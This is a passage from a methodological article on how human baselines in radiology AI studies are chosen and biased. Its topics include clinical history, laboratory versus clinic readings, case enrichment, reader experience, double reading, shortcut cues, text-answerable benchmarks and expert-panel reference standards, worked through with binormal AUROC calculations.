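This result comes from multiplying each signal by its own d′ and adding the two to give each patient a score. The average scores of diseased and healthy patients differ by d₁² + d₂², and the standard deviation within each group is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the combined d′. No other weighting does better, so 0.897 is what a radiologist would achieve by using the history perfectly.

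The history adds only 0.014 to the AUROC because the formula squares both values, and the history's square (0.36) is small next to the image's (2.83). The same history adds more when the image is hard to read. If the image alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, adding the history raises it to 0.75.

Overlapping signals usually add less. Among patients without lung cancer, for example, heavy smokers tend to have both a worrying history and scarred lungs that look suspicious on a scan. The history then repeats some of the image's mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the two signals within each group, the formula becomes:

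d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The combined AUROC is 0.890 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.886 at 0.2. At 0.36, the history adds nothing to the image.

### Experiments with clinical history

*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information. The information improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly. The effect was smaller in the ten studies that used real patient information than in the six that used plausible information invented by researchers. One reason may be that some real requests contain very little clinical information, as in the slider experiment.

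A later review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues covered 22 studies, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* Radiologists did better with a patient's clinical history in 15 studies, about the same in six and worse in one.

The size of the benefit varies widely. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment in which eight readers interpreted 109 X-rays of various kinds. Their average AUROC was 0.75 without the history and 0.84 with the request and the patient's chart. Under the binormal model, independent information would need an AUROC of about 0.77 on its own to produce this gain. In another experiment, with five readers and 247 chest X-rays, the history made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues also found little benefit in their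 slider experiment.

Some of this variation may come from how clearly the disease shows on the image. Early strokes are often hard to see on CT. In a hospital study that Castillo and colleagues include, stroke detection on CT was 59% accurate when the request contained relevant information and 47% when it did not. On MRI, accuracy was about 95% either way. The formula predicts this pattern, although the patients with informative requests may also have had more obvious strokes.

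History can also help by telling radiologists where to look, an effect the formula leaves out. In an experiment with nine readers and 64 X-rays of children, accuracy was 0.675 without the history and 0.745 when readers got it before seeing the image. When they got it after inspecting the image, accuracy was 0.693, not significantly better than without it. The order would not matter if the history were simply a second signal to add to the image. Similarly, when researchers told seven readers exactly where patients had symptoms, rather than giving a vague description such as "injured hand", the share of correct diagnoses rose from 72.3% to 80.3%.

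This affects how researchers should interpret results when the clinical history is missing. A model typically processes the whole image, so it depends less on a note of which finger is sore. A radiologist without that note may miss a fracture that would be obvious in a clinic, and the test will count the miss as a failure to read the image.

Incorrect clinical information can mislead the person reading an image. Castillo and colleagues cite a study of 100 CT reports, 19 of which changed after the radiologists saw the request. In five cases the request was incorrect, and in three of these the report became less accurate. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, describe a more extreme test in which 129 participants at a medical conference diagnosed pictures from inside the stomach. Two cases were identical but came with deliberately misleading information, and only 23%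 of participants gave them the same diagnosis.

The effect may also depend on the reader's experience. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a radiologist in training benefited more from clinical information than two experienced colleagues did. One trainee is too few to generalize from, but withholding the history could lower the human baseline more for junior readers than for experienced ones.

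### Earlier scans and other tests

An earlier scan can be more informative than a written history because it shows what has changed. A spot in the lung that has stayed the same for years is less worrying than one that has doubled in size.

In 2019, Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues at Google compared an AI with six radiologists on CT scans from lung cancer screening. Without earlier scans, the AI outperformed all six, with a false positive rate 11 percentage points lower and a false negative rate 5 points lower. When earlier scans were available, the AI and the radiologists performed about equally well. The AI could use the earlier scans too, so the result suggests that the radiologists gained more from them. The first comparison alone would have given a misleading impression of follow-up screening, in which most patients have an earlier scan.

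Comparing readings made with and without another test's results can also exaggerate the benefit of seeing those results. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) examined ultrasound readings in women with breast symptoms. The AUROC of the ultrasound readings was 4.6% higher when radiologists could also see the women's mammograms. But a doctor would take both tests into account anyway. When the researchers combined the mammogram result with each ultrasound reading, it made much less difference whether the radiologist had seen the mammogram while reading the ultrasound, because most of the apparent gain had come from the information in the mammogram itself.

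A radiologist's score may already take into account the patient's age and symptoms. A hospital can add this information to an AI's score afterwards, using a simple statistical model such as logistic regression. To compare the whole diagnostic job, researchers should do this before calculating the AI's AUROC. Otherwise the AI may seem worse than a radiologist only because its score didn't include the patient's age.

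### When the radiologists have more information

Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, compared an AI with ten breast radiologists on 663 examinations covering 1,024 breasts, 73 of which had cancer. The radiologists knew the patient's age, saw measurements of suspicious findings marked on the images, and had the technologist's notes, which might mention a lump the patient could feel or an area of pain. The AI had only the images. Its AUROC was 0.962, and the radiologists' average was 0.924.

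The AI therefore outperformed the radiologists by 0.038 despite having less information. The formula suggests that its lead in reading the image alone is only modestly larger. It also helps to allow for the radiologists' coarser scale, since they gave BI-RADS categories while the AI gave a finely graded score.

At the threshold for recommending a biopsy, the radiologists had an average sensitivity of 0.901 and specificity of 0.807. A binormal curve through that point has an AUROC of 0.936. At the same specificity, the AI's sensitivity was 0.945, which gives an AUROC of 0.959. This reduces the AI's lead from 0.038 to 0.023. Averaging the ten radiologists' points may still slightly understate their performance. If the age, measurements and notes contributed a d′ of 0.6 and were independent of the image, the radiologists' AUROC without them would have been about 0.928. The AI's lead on the image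 alone would then be about 0.031.

Here the effects of the coarse scale and the extra information on the gap partly cancel out. But the value of 0.6 is only an assumption. A note that a woman can feel a lump may add more information than that, or very little if the lump is plain on the ultrasound. Shen and colleagues could have measured the effect by having the radiologists read some cases without the notes.

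### When the model has more information

Miao, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Nomogram Combining Deep Learning and Radiomics for Predicting Malignancy*, gave the model an advantage by including information the radiologists lacked. They studied 1,098 patients with lung nodules (small spots), all of whom had surgery, so tissue examination could show which nodules were cancerous. Their model combined a neural network's analysis of the nodule with the patient's age and sex, the nodule's shape and border, and two measurements of the texture of fat in the chest. Three radiologists had the patients' details and clinical history but not the fat measurements.

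The researchers report the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity but no AUROC. They also tested a version of the model without the fat measurements, which allows a more even comparison. In the table, each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, with the radiologists' averages calculated from their individual results:

| Test set | Model without fat data | Radiologists | Model with fat data |
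|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 158 patients | 0.767, 0.729 | 0.846, 0.762 | 0.853, 0.882 |
| First external, 191 patients | 0.755, 0.813 | 0.781, 0.775 | 0.875, 0.857 |
| Second external, 199 patients | 0.795, 0.930 | 0.869, 0.862 | 0.871, 0.907 |

With the fat data, the model finds more cancers and raises fewer false alarms than the average radiologist in every test set. Without them, it does worse than the average radiologist on both measures in the internal set. In the two external sets, it still raises fewer false alarms but finds fewer cancers.

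In the internal set, the model had an AUROC of 0.835 without the fat measurements and 0.946 with them, while the fat measurements alone gave 0.864. The formula for independent signals predicts 0.929 for the combination. For the external sets, it predicts 0.959 and 0.955, and the reported values are 0.948 and 0.962. The predictions are close to the reported values, so the fat measurements and the other data seem to overlap very little.

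Whether this was an unfair advantage depends on what the comparison is meant to test. The fat was on the CT scan, in a slice just above the aortic arch, so using it could count as reading the image. No radiologist could judge these texture measurements by eye, though, and a hospital would be right to want software that can make them. But the result is weaker evidence that the model is better at examining nodules, which is what the radiologists were doing.

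The model's input also included radiologists' readings of the scan, although Miao and colleagues describe the model as classifying nodules independently of humans. One radiologist outlined the nodule and the area around it, and experienced radiologists recorded features such as whether its border was clear or blurred. A blurred border was among the strongest predictors of cancer.

### Cues in the image that nobody intended

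A model can also use information that the researchers did not mean to give it. One example is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the disease in a particular set of images but is not a sign of it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, cite earlier work in which medical image classifiers picked up on traces left by the scanner or on how the image was taken. If most diseased patients in a dataset come from one hospital, most healthy patients come from another, and the hospitals use different scanners, a model can partly infer the diagnosis from the type of scanner.

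Portable X-rays are another example. Staff take them at the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the X-ray department, and the film is often marked as portable. If 60% of patients with pneumonia have a portable X-ray, compared with 20% of patients without pneumonia, the marker alone gives an AUROC of (0.60 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.70. A model that reads the lungs with an AUROC of 0.883 and also makes the best use of the marker would reach 0.910, which is 0.027 higher than an equally skilled radiologist who ignored the marker.

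That advantage can become a disadvantage at another hospital. If 40% of patients there have portable X-rays, whether or not they have pneumonia, the marker doesn't help identify pneumonia, but the model still raises its score whenever the marker appears. Its AUROC falls to 0.854, about 0.03 below the radiologist's.

Radiologists can see the marker too, and they may reasonably take a bedside X-ray as a sign that the patient is very ill. They can ignore the marker if it stops being informative, for example when a hospital starts using portable machines for everyone, but a model will not adjust unless someone retrains it.

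Researchers can cover markers or crop them out. Shen and colleagues removed the edges of the ultrasound images, where text about the patient and the equipment usually appears. Scanner traces run through the whole image and are harder to remove, so testing at other hospitals is a better safeguard, provided those hospitals don't have the same link between equipment and disease. Miao and colleagues tested their model at two other hospitals and found that its performance did not depend on the CT scanner version or slice thickness. This makes it less likely that scanner traces explain the fat result.

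### Answering questions without the image

Vision-language models accept an image and a question about it in ordinary language. The question can reveal the answer. For example, asking where the fluid is implies that there is fluid.

For *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a language model, to turn radiologists' reports into about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On 200 randomly chosen cases, a medical model called MedGemma answered 83.84% correctly, while three residents, doctors still training to become radiologists, scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%. The researchers called this the first time that AI had consistently surpassed experts at interpreting chest X-rays, although the comparison included only residents.

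Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, then trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of these questions with the images removed. It outperformed the leading multimodal models on test questions it had not seen, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written.

This undermines the earlier claim but doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the X-rays. A model can score high on these questions without any skill at reading images, so the comparison with the residents cannot establish that MedGemma reads X-rays better than they do. The residents had not trained on thousands of such questions and had less chance to learn their patterns. A better test would have compared MedGemma's scores with and without the image, then compared MedGemma with the residents on questions the text-only model could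 not answer.

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six general and medical benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Part of that can come from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses at random without it would keep 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% of its accuracy. The small text-only model is stronger evidence because it outperformed models that had the images.

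Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems received only the text, without the images. One of these scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five vision-language models, which scored 47.9% and 46.6%. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so the correct answer was always yes. The same text-only system scored 91.8% on this block, mainly because it tended to answer yes.

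The researchers also swapped each X-ray for one from a patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite, and left the question unchanged. A system that had read the image correctly should then change its answer. Three of the vision-language models, and a system that used only the image, changed about half of their originally correct answers. One vision-language model answered yes to every question.

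Lotfinia and colleagues compared the systems with two radiologists on a balanced set of 200 cases, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. This contrasts sharply with the residents' lower scores than AI, but the models, readers and questions all differed, so removing the textual cues may explain only part of the contrast. The test also left out the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't show how they would compare with radiologists.

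Better questions can largely prevent models from answering correctly from the text alone. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions on CT and MRI scans, accuracy fell close to chance when models weren't given the images. The medical models then mostly chose "no pathology seen", which was right only for normal scans.

Clinical history can have a similar effect on models when researchers provide it openly. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, clinical context raised the models' overall diagnostic accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. The models often based their diagnosis on the symptoms or the patient's age without citing any specific feature of the image. Giving models and radiologists the same history therefore equalizes their information, but the result no longer measures how well either reads the scan.

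### Should radiologists get the history?

The main argument for withholding the history is that everyone then works from the same image, which makes a difference in accuracy easier to interpret. The history can also reveal the diagnosis, for instance if the scan was requested to check the spread of a known cancer. And it can mislead readers, as it did the participants at the medical conference. Boone and colleagues note that for this reason researchers generally accept that readers should be kept unaware of earlier tests, although this differs from daily practice.

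Radiologists are trained to use the clinical history, so a test without it measures them at a task they seldom do. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors looked for pneumothorax on X-rays of patients lying down, without any clinical data. In their own unit, they would know which patients were suddenly short of breath, so their unaided results are a poor estimate of how often such doctors miss a pneumothorax in practice. The handicap is greater if the reference standard comes from a panel that had the history, because the readers are then marked against information they never received.

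A study can compare the AI with radiologists both with and without the clinical history. One group of radiologists reads half of the cases with the history and half without, and a second group has the halves reversed. The researchers calculate the AI's AUROC from its image score alone and again after adding the same history. They then compare the AI's image-only result with the radiologists' to measure skill at reading scans, and compare the results with history to measure performance on the whole diagnostic job. The history must include only what was recorded by the time of the scan, since later notes may already contain the diagnosis. Radiologists in routine care already have the history, but their readings differ from test readings in other ways too.

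## Test readings compared with clinical readings

Even when a reader study gives radiologists a good screen and the patient's history, they are reading outside their normal work. Researchers can test whether this changes their performance by asking them to reread scans they have already read in the clinic and comparing the two decisions on each scan.

### Rereading mammograms from the clinic

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists each reread screening mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had read in the clinic. Both sets were enriched. The radiologists graded the mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, and the researchers compared their recommendations to recall women for further tests with the original clinical recommendations.

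Judged by sensitivity and specificity, the radiologists did significantly better on average in the clinic than in the test (P = .035), and their results varied less (P < .01). A p-value does not measure the size of a difference, so researchers can't use it to work out how much to add to a test-set AUROC. Because results varied more in the test, an average operating point could also understate the radiologists' performance by more there than in the clinic.

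However, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis software available only for the clinical readings. They ran their own comparison in Australia under more equal conditions. Ten expert screen readers (nine radiologists and one other doctor) each reread about 200 mammograms from their own clinical work. Five of them did this twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory with the same viewing software. They had the available earlier mammograms both times. The other five read in the laboratory without earlier mammograms. Another five readers read one set twice in the laboratory, to show how consistent readers are when conditions stay the same.

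Soh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which has a maximum of 1. With only two readings per case, a W of 0.5 means no correlation, so the table also shows the approximate rank correlation, 2W − 1.

| Readings compared | Kendall's W | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic and test at the usual workplace, with earlier mammograms | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinic and laboratory, with earlier mammograms | 0.73 | 0.46 |
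| Clinic and laboratory, without earlier mammograms | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Same laboratory test taken twice | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When they had earlier mammograms, the readers' test readings agreed with their clinical decisions nearly as well as readers agree with themselves on a repeated test. This holds more for the group than for individuals, since W fell below 0.7 in six of the 15 individual comparisons.

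The readers also tended to score higher in the tests than in the clinic, apparently because they found more cancers, although the differences in sensitivity were not significant. The choice of cases alone could produce this result. A full set had 20 cancers, ten that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that they had missed, so clinical sensitivity was 50% by design. If the reader finds 90% of the first ten on rereading and 50% of the other ten, sensitivity rises to 70% with no change in skill. The five readers who took the same test twice had a median sensitivity of 70% both times.

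Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, tested 83 US radiologists on sets of about 110 mammograms. Sensitivity was 72% to 83% in the tests, almost the same as when these mammograms were first read in the clinic, mostly by other radiologists. Specificity was higher in the tests (62% to 69%) than in the original clinical readings (47% to 62%). But the same 83 radiologists averaged 91% specificity in their daily practice, so the sets must have included unusually many healthy women whom a radiologist had recalled. A second radiologist would probably clear some of these women, whether in a test or in the clinic.

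The three studies therefore don't justify a fixed correction in either direction. The extra software may explain some of the clinic's advantage in Gur and colleagues' experiment, and case selection may explain the better test results in the other two.

Miglioretti and colleagues also checked whether the radiologists who did best in the tests did best in the clinic. The rank correlations were only 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was statistically significant. They were low partly because the clinical figures are noisy. The radiologists in the sensitivity analysis had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer in the preceding three years, so the measured sensitivity of a radiologist whose true sensitivity is 87% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. On test sets with fewer and subtler cancers, the correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46. An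 AI that beats most radiologists in a test may therefore not beat the same radiologists in the clinic.

### Enriched case sets and shifted thresholds

Signal detection theory helps separate a change in ability from a change in caution. Alongside d′, which measures ability, it uses a second number, c, for how strict the reader's threshold is:

c = ½ × [Φ⁻¹(specificity) − Φ⁻¹(sensitivity)]

Changing c moves the operating point along the ROC curve, while changing d′ moves the reader to a different curve with a different AUROC.

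The preprint *What can reader studies of radiologist use of AI models teach us* applies this theory to a study of Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software, with 20 radiologists, 1,163 cases and 127 findings. The original study, *Effect of a comprehensive deep learning model*, reported an average AUROC of 0.713 for unaided radiologists, 0.808 for radiologists with AI and 0.957 for the AI alone. In the preprint's models, radiologists with AI distinguished the findings better but also used a lower threshold, which raised their false-positive rate. The AUROCs alone would not have revealed the lower threshold. The preprint also argues that reader studies tend to underestimate people because they aggregate results, which is consistent with the problems with averaged operating points and pooled scores.

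In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas half of the cases in a reader study may be cancers. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

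Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for this effect at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of 14 radiologists at a hospital in Boston. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours. The last three columns in the table follow from the reported error rates under the equal-variance binormal model:

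| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.79 | −0.28 | 0.90 |

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lower threshold in the laboratory, but at the laboratory's specificity, a lower threshold alone would have reduced the miss rate only to 23%. The rest of the difference could be chance, given the small number of cases. It could also be a real gain in detection, because people who expect few targets tend to stop searching sooner as well as dismiss doubtful targets. A radiologist who stops too soon may never see the cancer, and such misses lower the AUROC.

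Evans and colleagues changed the setting and the share of cancers together. To isolate the share of cancers, Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, ran five reader studies with 20 radiologists each. The mammograms came from DMIST, a large screening trial, and all showed dense breasts, in which cancers are harder to see. In three studies, most of the healthy women had mammograms that radiologists in the trial had judged normal or benign. In the other two, nearly all the healthy women had mammograms that radiologists had flagged for further tests. The results for digital mammograms were:

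| Case set | Share with cancer | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary healthy cases | 10.6% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mostly ordinary healthy cases | 26.6% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Mostly ordinary healthy cases | 45.6% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Difficult healthy cases | 26.1% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Difficult healthy cases | 45.2% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Original trial | 0.8% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

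In the first three sets, radiologists recalled more women when the share of cancers was higher, but the radiologists' AUROC hardly changed. Radiologists in the trial were far stricter about whom they recalled than those in any of the tests. Gallas and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on blood clots in the lungs in which the AUROC did change with the share of diseased patients, so it may not be stable for every task.

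Difficult healthy cases lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.08. These cases can bias a comparison with AI because a radiologist had already misread them. Other radiologists are likely to find them suspicious too, whereas an AI that makes different mistakes may not.

The trial's AUROC of 0.78 is weak evidence that radiologists separate the cases better in a clinic than in a test. For film mammograms, the trial's AUROC was 0.68, lower than the 0.73 to 0.74 in the ordinary sets. The trial also pooled scores from different radiologists, and the test readers had uncalibrated monitors, differently processed digital images and no earlier mammograms.

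If researchers collect graded scores, a threshold shift caused by enrichment should have little effect on the radiologists' AUROC. The shift matters more if they compare sensitivity and specificity, or if they calculate the AUROC from a single yes-or-no point by joining it to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines.

### Consequences, scoring forms and time

Gallas and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be less vigilant in a reader study because a wrong answer harms no patient. Inattention would lower the AUROC, because an overlooked tumour gets the same score as healthy tissue. A reader who pays full attention but worries less about unnecessary recalls moves along the ROC curve, gaining sensitivity and losing specificity, without changing the AUROC.

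Evidence for inattention in tests is limited. Evans and colleagues expected motivation to be higher in the clinic, yet the radiologists missed more cancers there. In the slider experiment, paying for accuracy made no detectable difference, and the study readings were as accurate as the original reports. Soh and colleagues considered whether the Australian limits on recall rates, 10% at a woman's first screening and 5% at later ones, made readers more reluctant to recall women in the clinic. If so, specificity should have fallen in the tests, but it changed little.

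The scoring form can differ more from radiologists' usual work than the room does. In a *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (2022), Gallas warns that ROC scores are foreign to clinicians and recommends asking for the usual clinical decision before the score. In the study with mammograms from DMIST, radiologists decided whether to recall the woman and then scored that decision on a 101-point scale. Every recalled woman therefore ranked above every woman who was not recalled, and the ROC curve passed through the radiologist's operating point. If radiologists used the scale badly, their scores could still distort the rest of the curve and change the AUROC.

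Where radiologists read a test set seems to matter little by itself. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test-set readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and found no significant overall difference. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, but Soh and colleagues' nearly identical agreement figures for the workplace and the laboratory also suggest that location has little effect.

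Long reading sessions may affect both readers' caution and their accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of several reader studies, four of which had recorded reading times. Time per case fell by 9% to 23% during the sessions. The three studies with the longest sessions also showed a fall in sensitivity or a rise in specificity. Readers could have adopted a stricter threshold as they got used to an enriched set, which would not change the AUROC. Fatigue that made them miss visible disease would lower it. Radiologists also get tired at work, so a short, unhurried test could overstate their performance in a busy clinic.

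### One AI and six human baselines

A study of breast ultrasound shows how much the choice of human baseline can matter. *Deep learning based on ultrasound images assists breast lesion diagnosis in China* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared an AI with the original clinical assessments and with five radiologists who read saved images. The comparison covered 201 women, 88 with malignant lumps and 113 with benign ones. The AI's AUROC was 0.924.

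| Human baseline | AUROC | AI's AUROC minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinical assessments | 0.969 | −0.045 |
| Expert, more than 18 years of experience | 0.935 | −0.011 |
| Radiologist, more than 8 years | 0.901 | +0.023 |
| Radiologist, less than 3 years | 0.852 | +0.072 |
| Radiologist, less than 3 years | 0.795 | +0.129 |
| Radiologist, less than 3 years | 0.778 | +0.146 |

The AI performed significantly worse than the clinical assessments, similarly to the two experienced test readers, and significantly better than the three inexperienced ones. The five test readers averaged 0.852, so a paper that reported only this average would have shown the AI ahead by 0.072.

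In the clinic, the original radiologists examined the women in person, could move the probe, knew more about the patients, and could use colour Doppler, which shows blood flow, and elastography, which measures stiffness. All had more than three years of experience with breast ultrasound. The test readers saw only ordinary greyscale images. The difference of 0.034 between the clinic and the expert therefore can't be attributed to a laboratory effect alone.

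The AI looks better when judged by accuracy at the study's thresholds instead of by AUROC. With BI-RADS 4a or higher counted as positive, the original radiologists missed one of the 88 cancers but raised false alarms for 53 of the 113 women with benign lumps. The AI missed nine cancers and raised 20 false alarms, for an accuracy of 86%, compared with 73% for the clinical assessments. Whether 33 fewer false alarms justify eight more missed cancers is a medical judgement that can't be settled by comparing accuracy.

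The false-alarm count probably makes the clinical assessments look worse than they were, because Gu and colleagues included only women who had a biopsy or surgery. That likely left out many women whose lumps the original radiologists had confidently judged benign.

### Specialists, generalists and trainees

The readers' experience can change the baseline more than most other factors. Only 6% of the 83 radiologists tested by Miglioretti and colleagues considered themselves breast imaging specialists, so a panel of academic breast radiologists would poorly represent the doctors who read mammograms at many American clinics. A panel of trainees would too, unless the software is meant to help or replace trainees.

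*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) compared 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms with seven who did not. All of them read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Sensitivity was similar, at 85% for the routine readers and 84% for the others, but the routine readers had a specificity of 66%, compared with 56% for the others. The routine readers raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, so the groups differed in ability and not only in caution. Under the equal-variance binormal model, these results correspond to an AUROC difference of about 0.06.

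In routine work the difference can be harder to detect. AuntMinnie's *Breast imagers have the edge but general rads hold their own* describes a comparison in which three specialists found 2.5 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms and six generalists found 2. The two groups read different women's mammograms, so part of that difference could come from the patients.

A study should recruit the kind of readers the AI would work with or replace, and report results by experience level. If it mixes experience levels, the average depends on how many readers it recruits from each. In Gu and colleagues' study, replacing one inexperienced reader with a second expert would have raised the average by about 0.02 to 0.03.

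### Clinics with two readers

In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. The readers need not be radiologists. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) describes a Dutch study in which two radiographers, who normally take the images, read 106,093 mammograms before two radiologists did. Where clinics use this double reading, the baseline for an AI system that would replace both readers is the result of the whole process.

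Two readers together can rank patients better than either one alone. Suppose that each has a d′ of 1.683, an AUROC of 0.883, and that their suspicion scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The formula for combining two signals then gives:

d′ = 1.683 × √(2 ÷ 1.5) = 1.943

AUROC = Φ(1.943 ÷ √2) = 0.915

An AI with an AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.017 higher than each reader alone and 0.015 lower than the pair. The formula assumes that the two readers combine their suspicions perfectly. Real pairs usually discuss only the cases they disagree on, so the benefit of pairing may be smaller.

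*Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies with both kinds of baseline. In three large studies, covering 79,910 women, researchers compared 36 AI systems with the radiologists' original decisions. They found that 34 of the systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more. In five smaller laboratory studies, all five AI systems were more accurate than a single radiologist, although in three of these studies the AI was assisting a radiologist. These systems are now old, and the two groups of studies used different software and cases, so the human baseline is only one possible reason for the different results.

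Clinical decisions can be a more realistic baseline than test readings and still be too favourable to the radiologists because, unlike test readings, they determined which women had further tests. When the original radiologist recalled a woman, those tests could reveal a cancer. If only the AI would have recalled her, she had no such tests, and the AI's correct warning counts as a false alarm unless the cancer appears during follow-up.

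A programme that would replace only one of its two readers needs to compare two radiologists with a radiologist paired with AI. An AI with an AUROC of 0.85 is worse than either reader in the example. But if the correlation between its scores and the remaining reader's is only 0.2, the formula gives the mixed pair an AUROC of 0.925, slightly better than the two radiologists' 0.915.

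## Radiologist opinion as the definition of disease

Screening programmes use a second radiologist to catch the first one's mistakes. Many studies of imaging AI, including MURA, go further and treat the combined opinion of several radiologists as the truth, so their AUROCs measure agreement with a panel.

### Why researchers use panels

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) write in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test. Agarwal and colleagues say the same of most findings on chest X-rays. For example, doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only with more imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy.

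Where a better test does exist, doctors order it mainly for patients whose scan already looked suspicious. This is the selective labels problem, and it can make two equally good readers look very different. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have a tumour. A radiologist flags 80 of the patients with tumours and 90 of the 900 without, and only the flagged patients go on to have a CT scan. An AI flags the same numbers, but its mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's. It therefore catches 64 of the tumours the radiologist found and 16 of the 20 the radiologist missed. If the researchers count everyone who had no CT scan as healthy, they get these results:

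| | Radiologist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Measured sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| True false-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 9.8% | 11.5% |

The 16 extra tumours count as false alarms by the AI. Restricting the study to the 170 patients with a CT scan would not help, because the radiologist flagged all of them and so would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

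A panel avoids this problem because its members read every patient's X-ray, whether or not anyone suspected disease. Agarwal and colleagues cite this as one reason they used a panel in their slider experiment.

### How a panel reaches its answer

The simplest way to combine radiologists' opinions is a majority vote among radiologists who read the images separately. Averaging the panel's probabilities, as in the slider experiment, gives more weight to a confident radiologist than to a hesitant one. Some researchers let the panel discuss its disagreements, and others count a finding as present if any member saw it.

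Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared several of these methods on 1,100 chest X-rays from India. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each image, then discussed disagreements within their own panel through anonymous written comments. The table shows how well the two sides agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the labels are completely unreliable.

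| Finding | One radiologist per side | Majority vote | Any one of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best method depends on why radiologists disagree. They disagreed about fractures mostly because one had been overlooked by some radiologists, who usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. One positive vote is therefore good evidence of a fracture. With oedema, they disagreed about how much fluid was enough to count, so one positive vote may only mean that one radiologist had a low threshold.

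No method made the panels agree well on nodules. After discussion, one panel also reported 25 to 66 more positive cases than the other for each finding except fractures. An AI's AUROC on the same X-rays could therefore depend on which panel supplied the labels. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check the labels against, so even good agreement would show only that the labels are reproducible.

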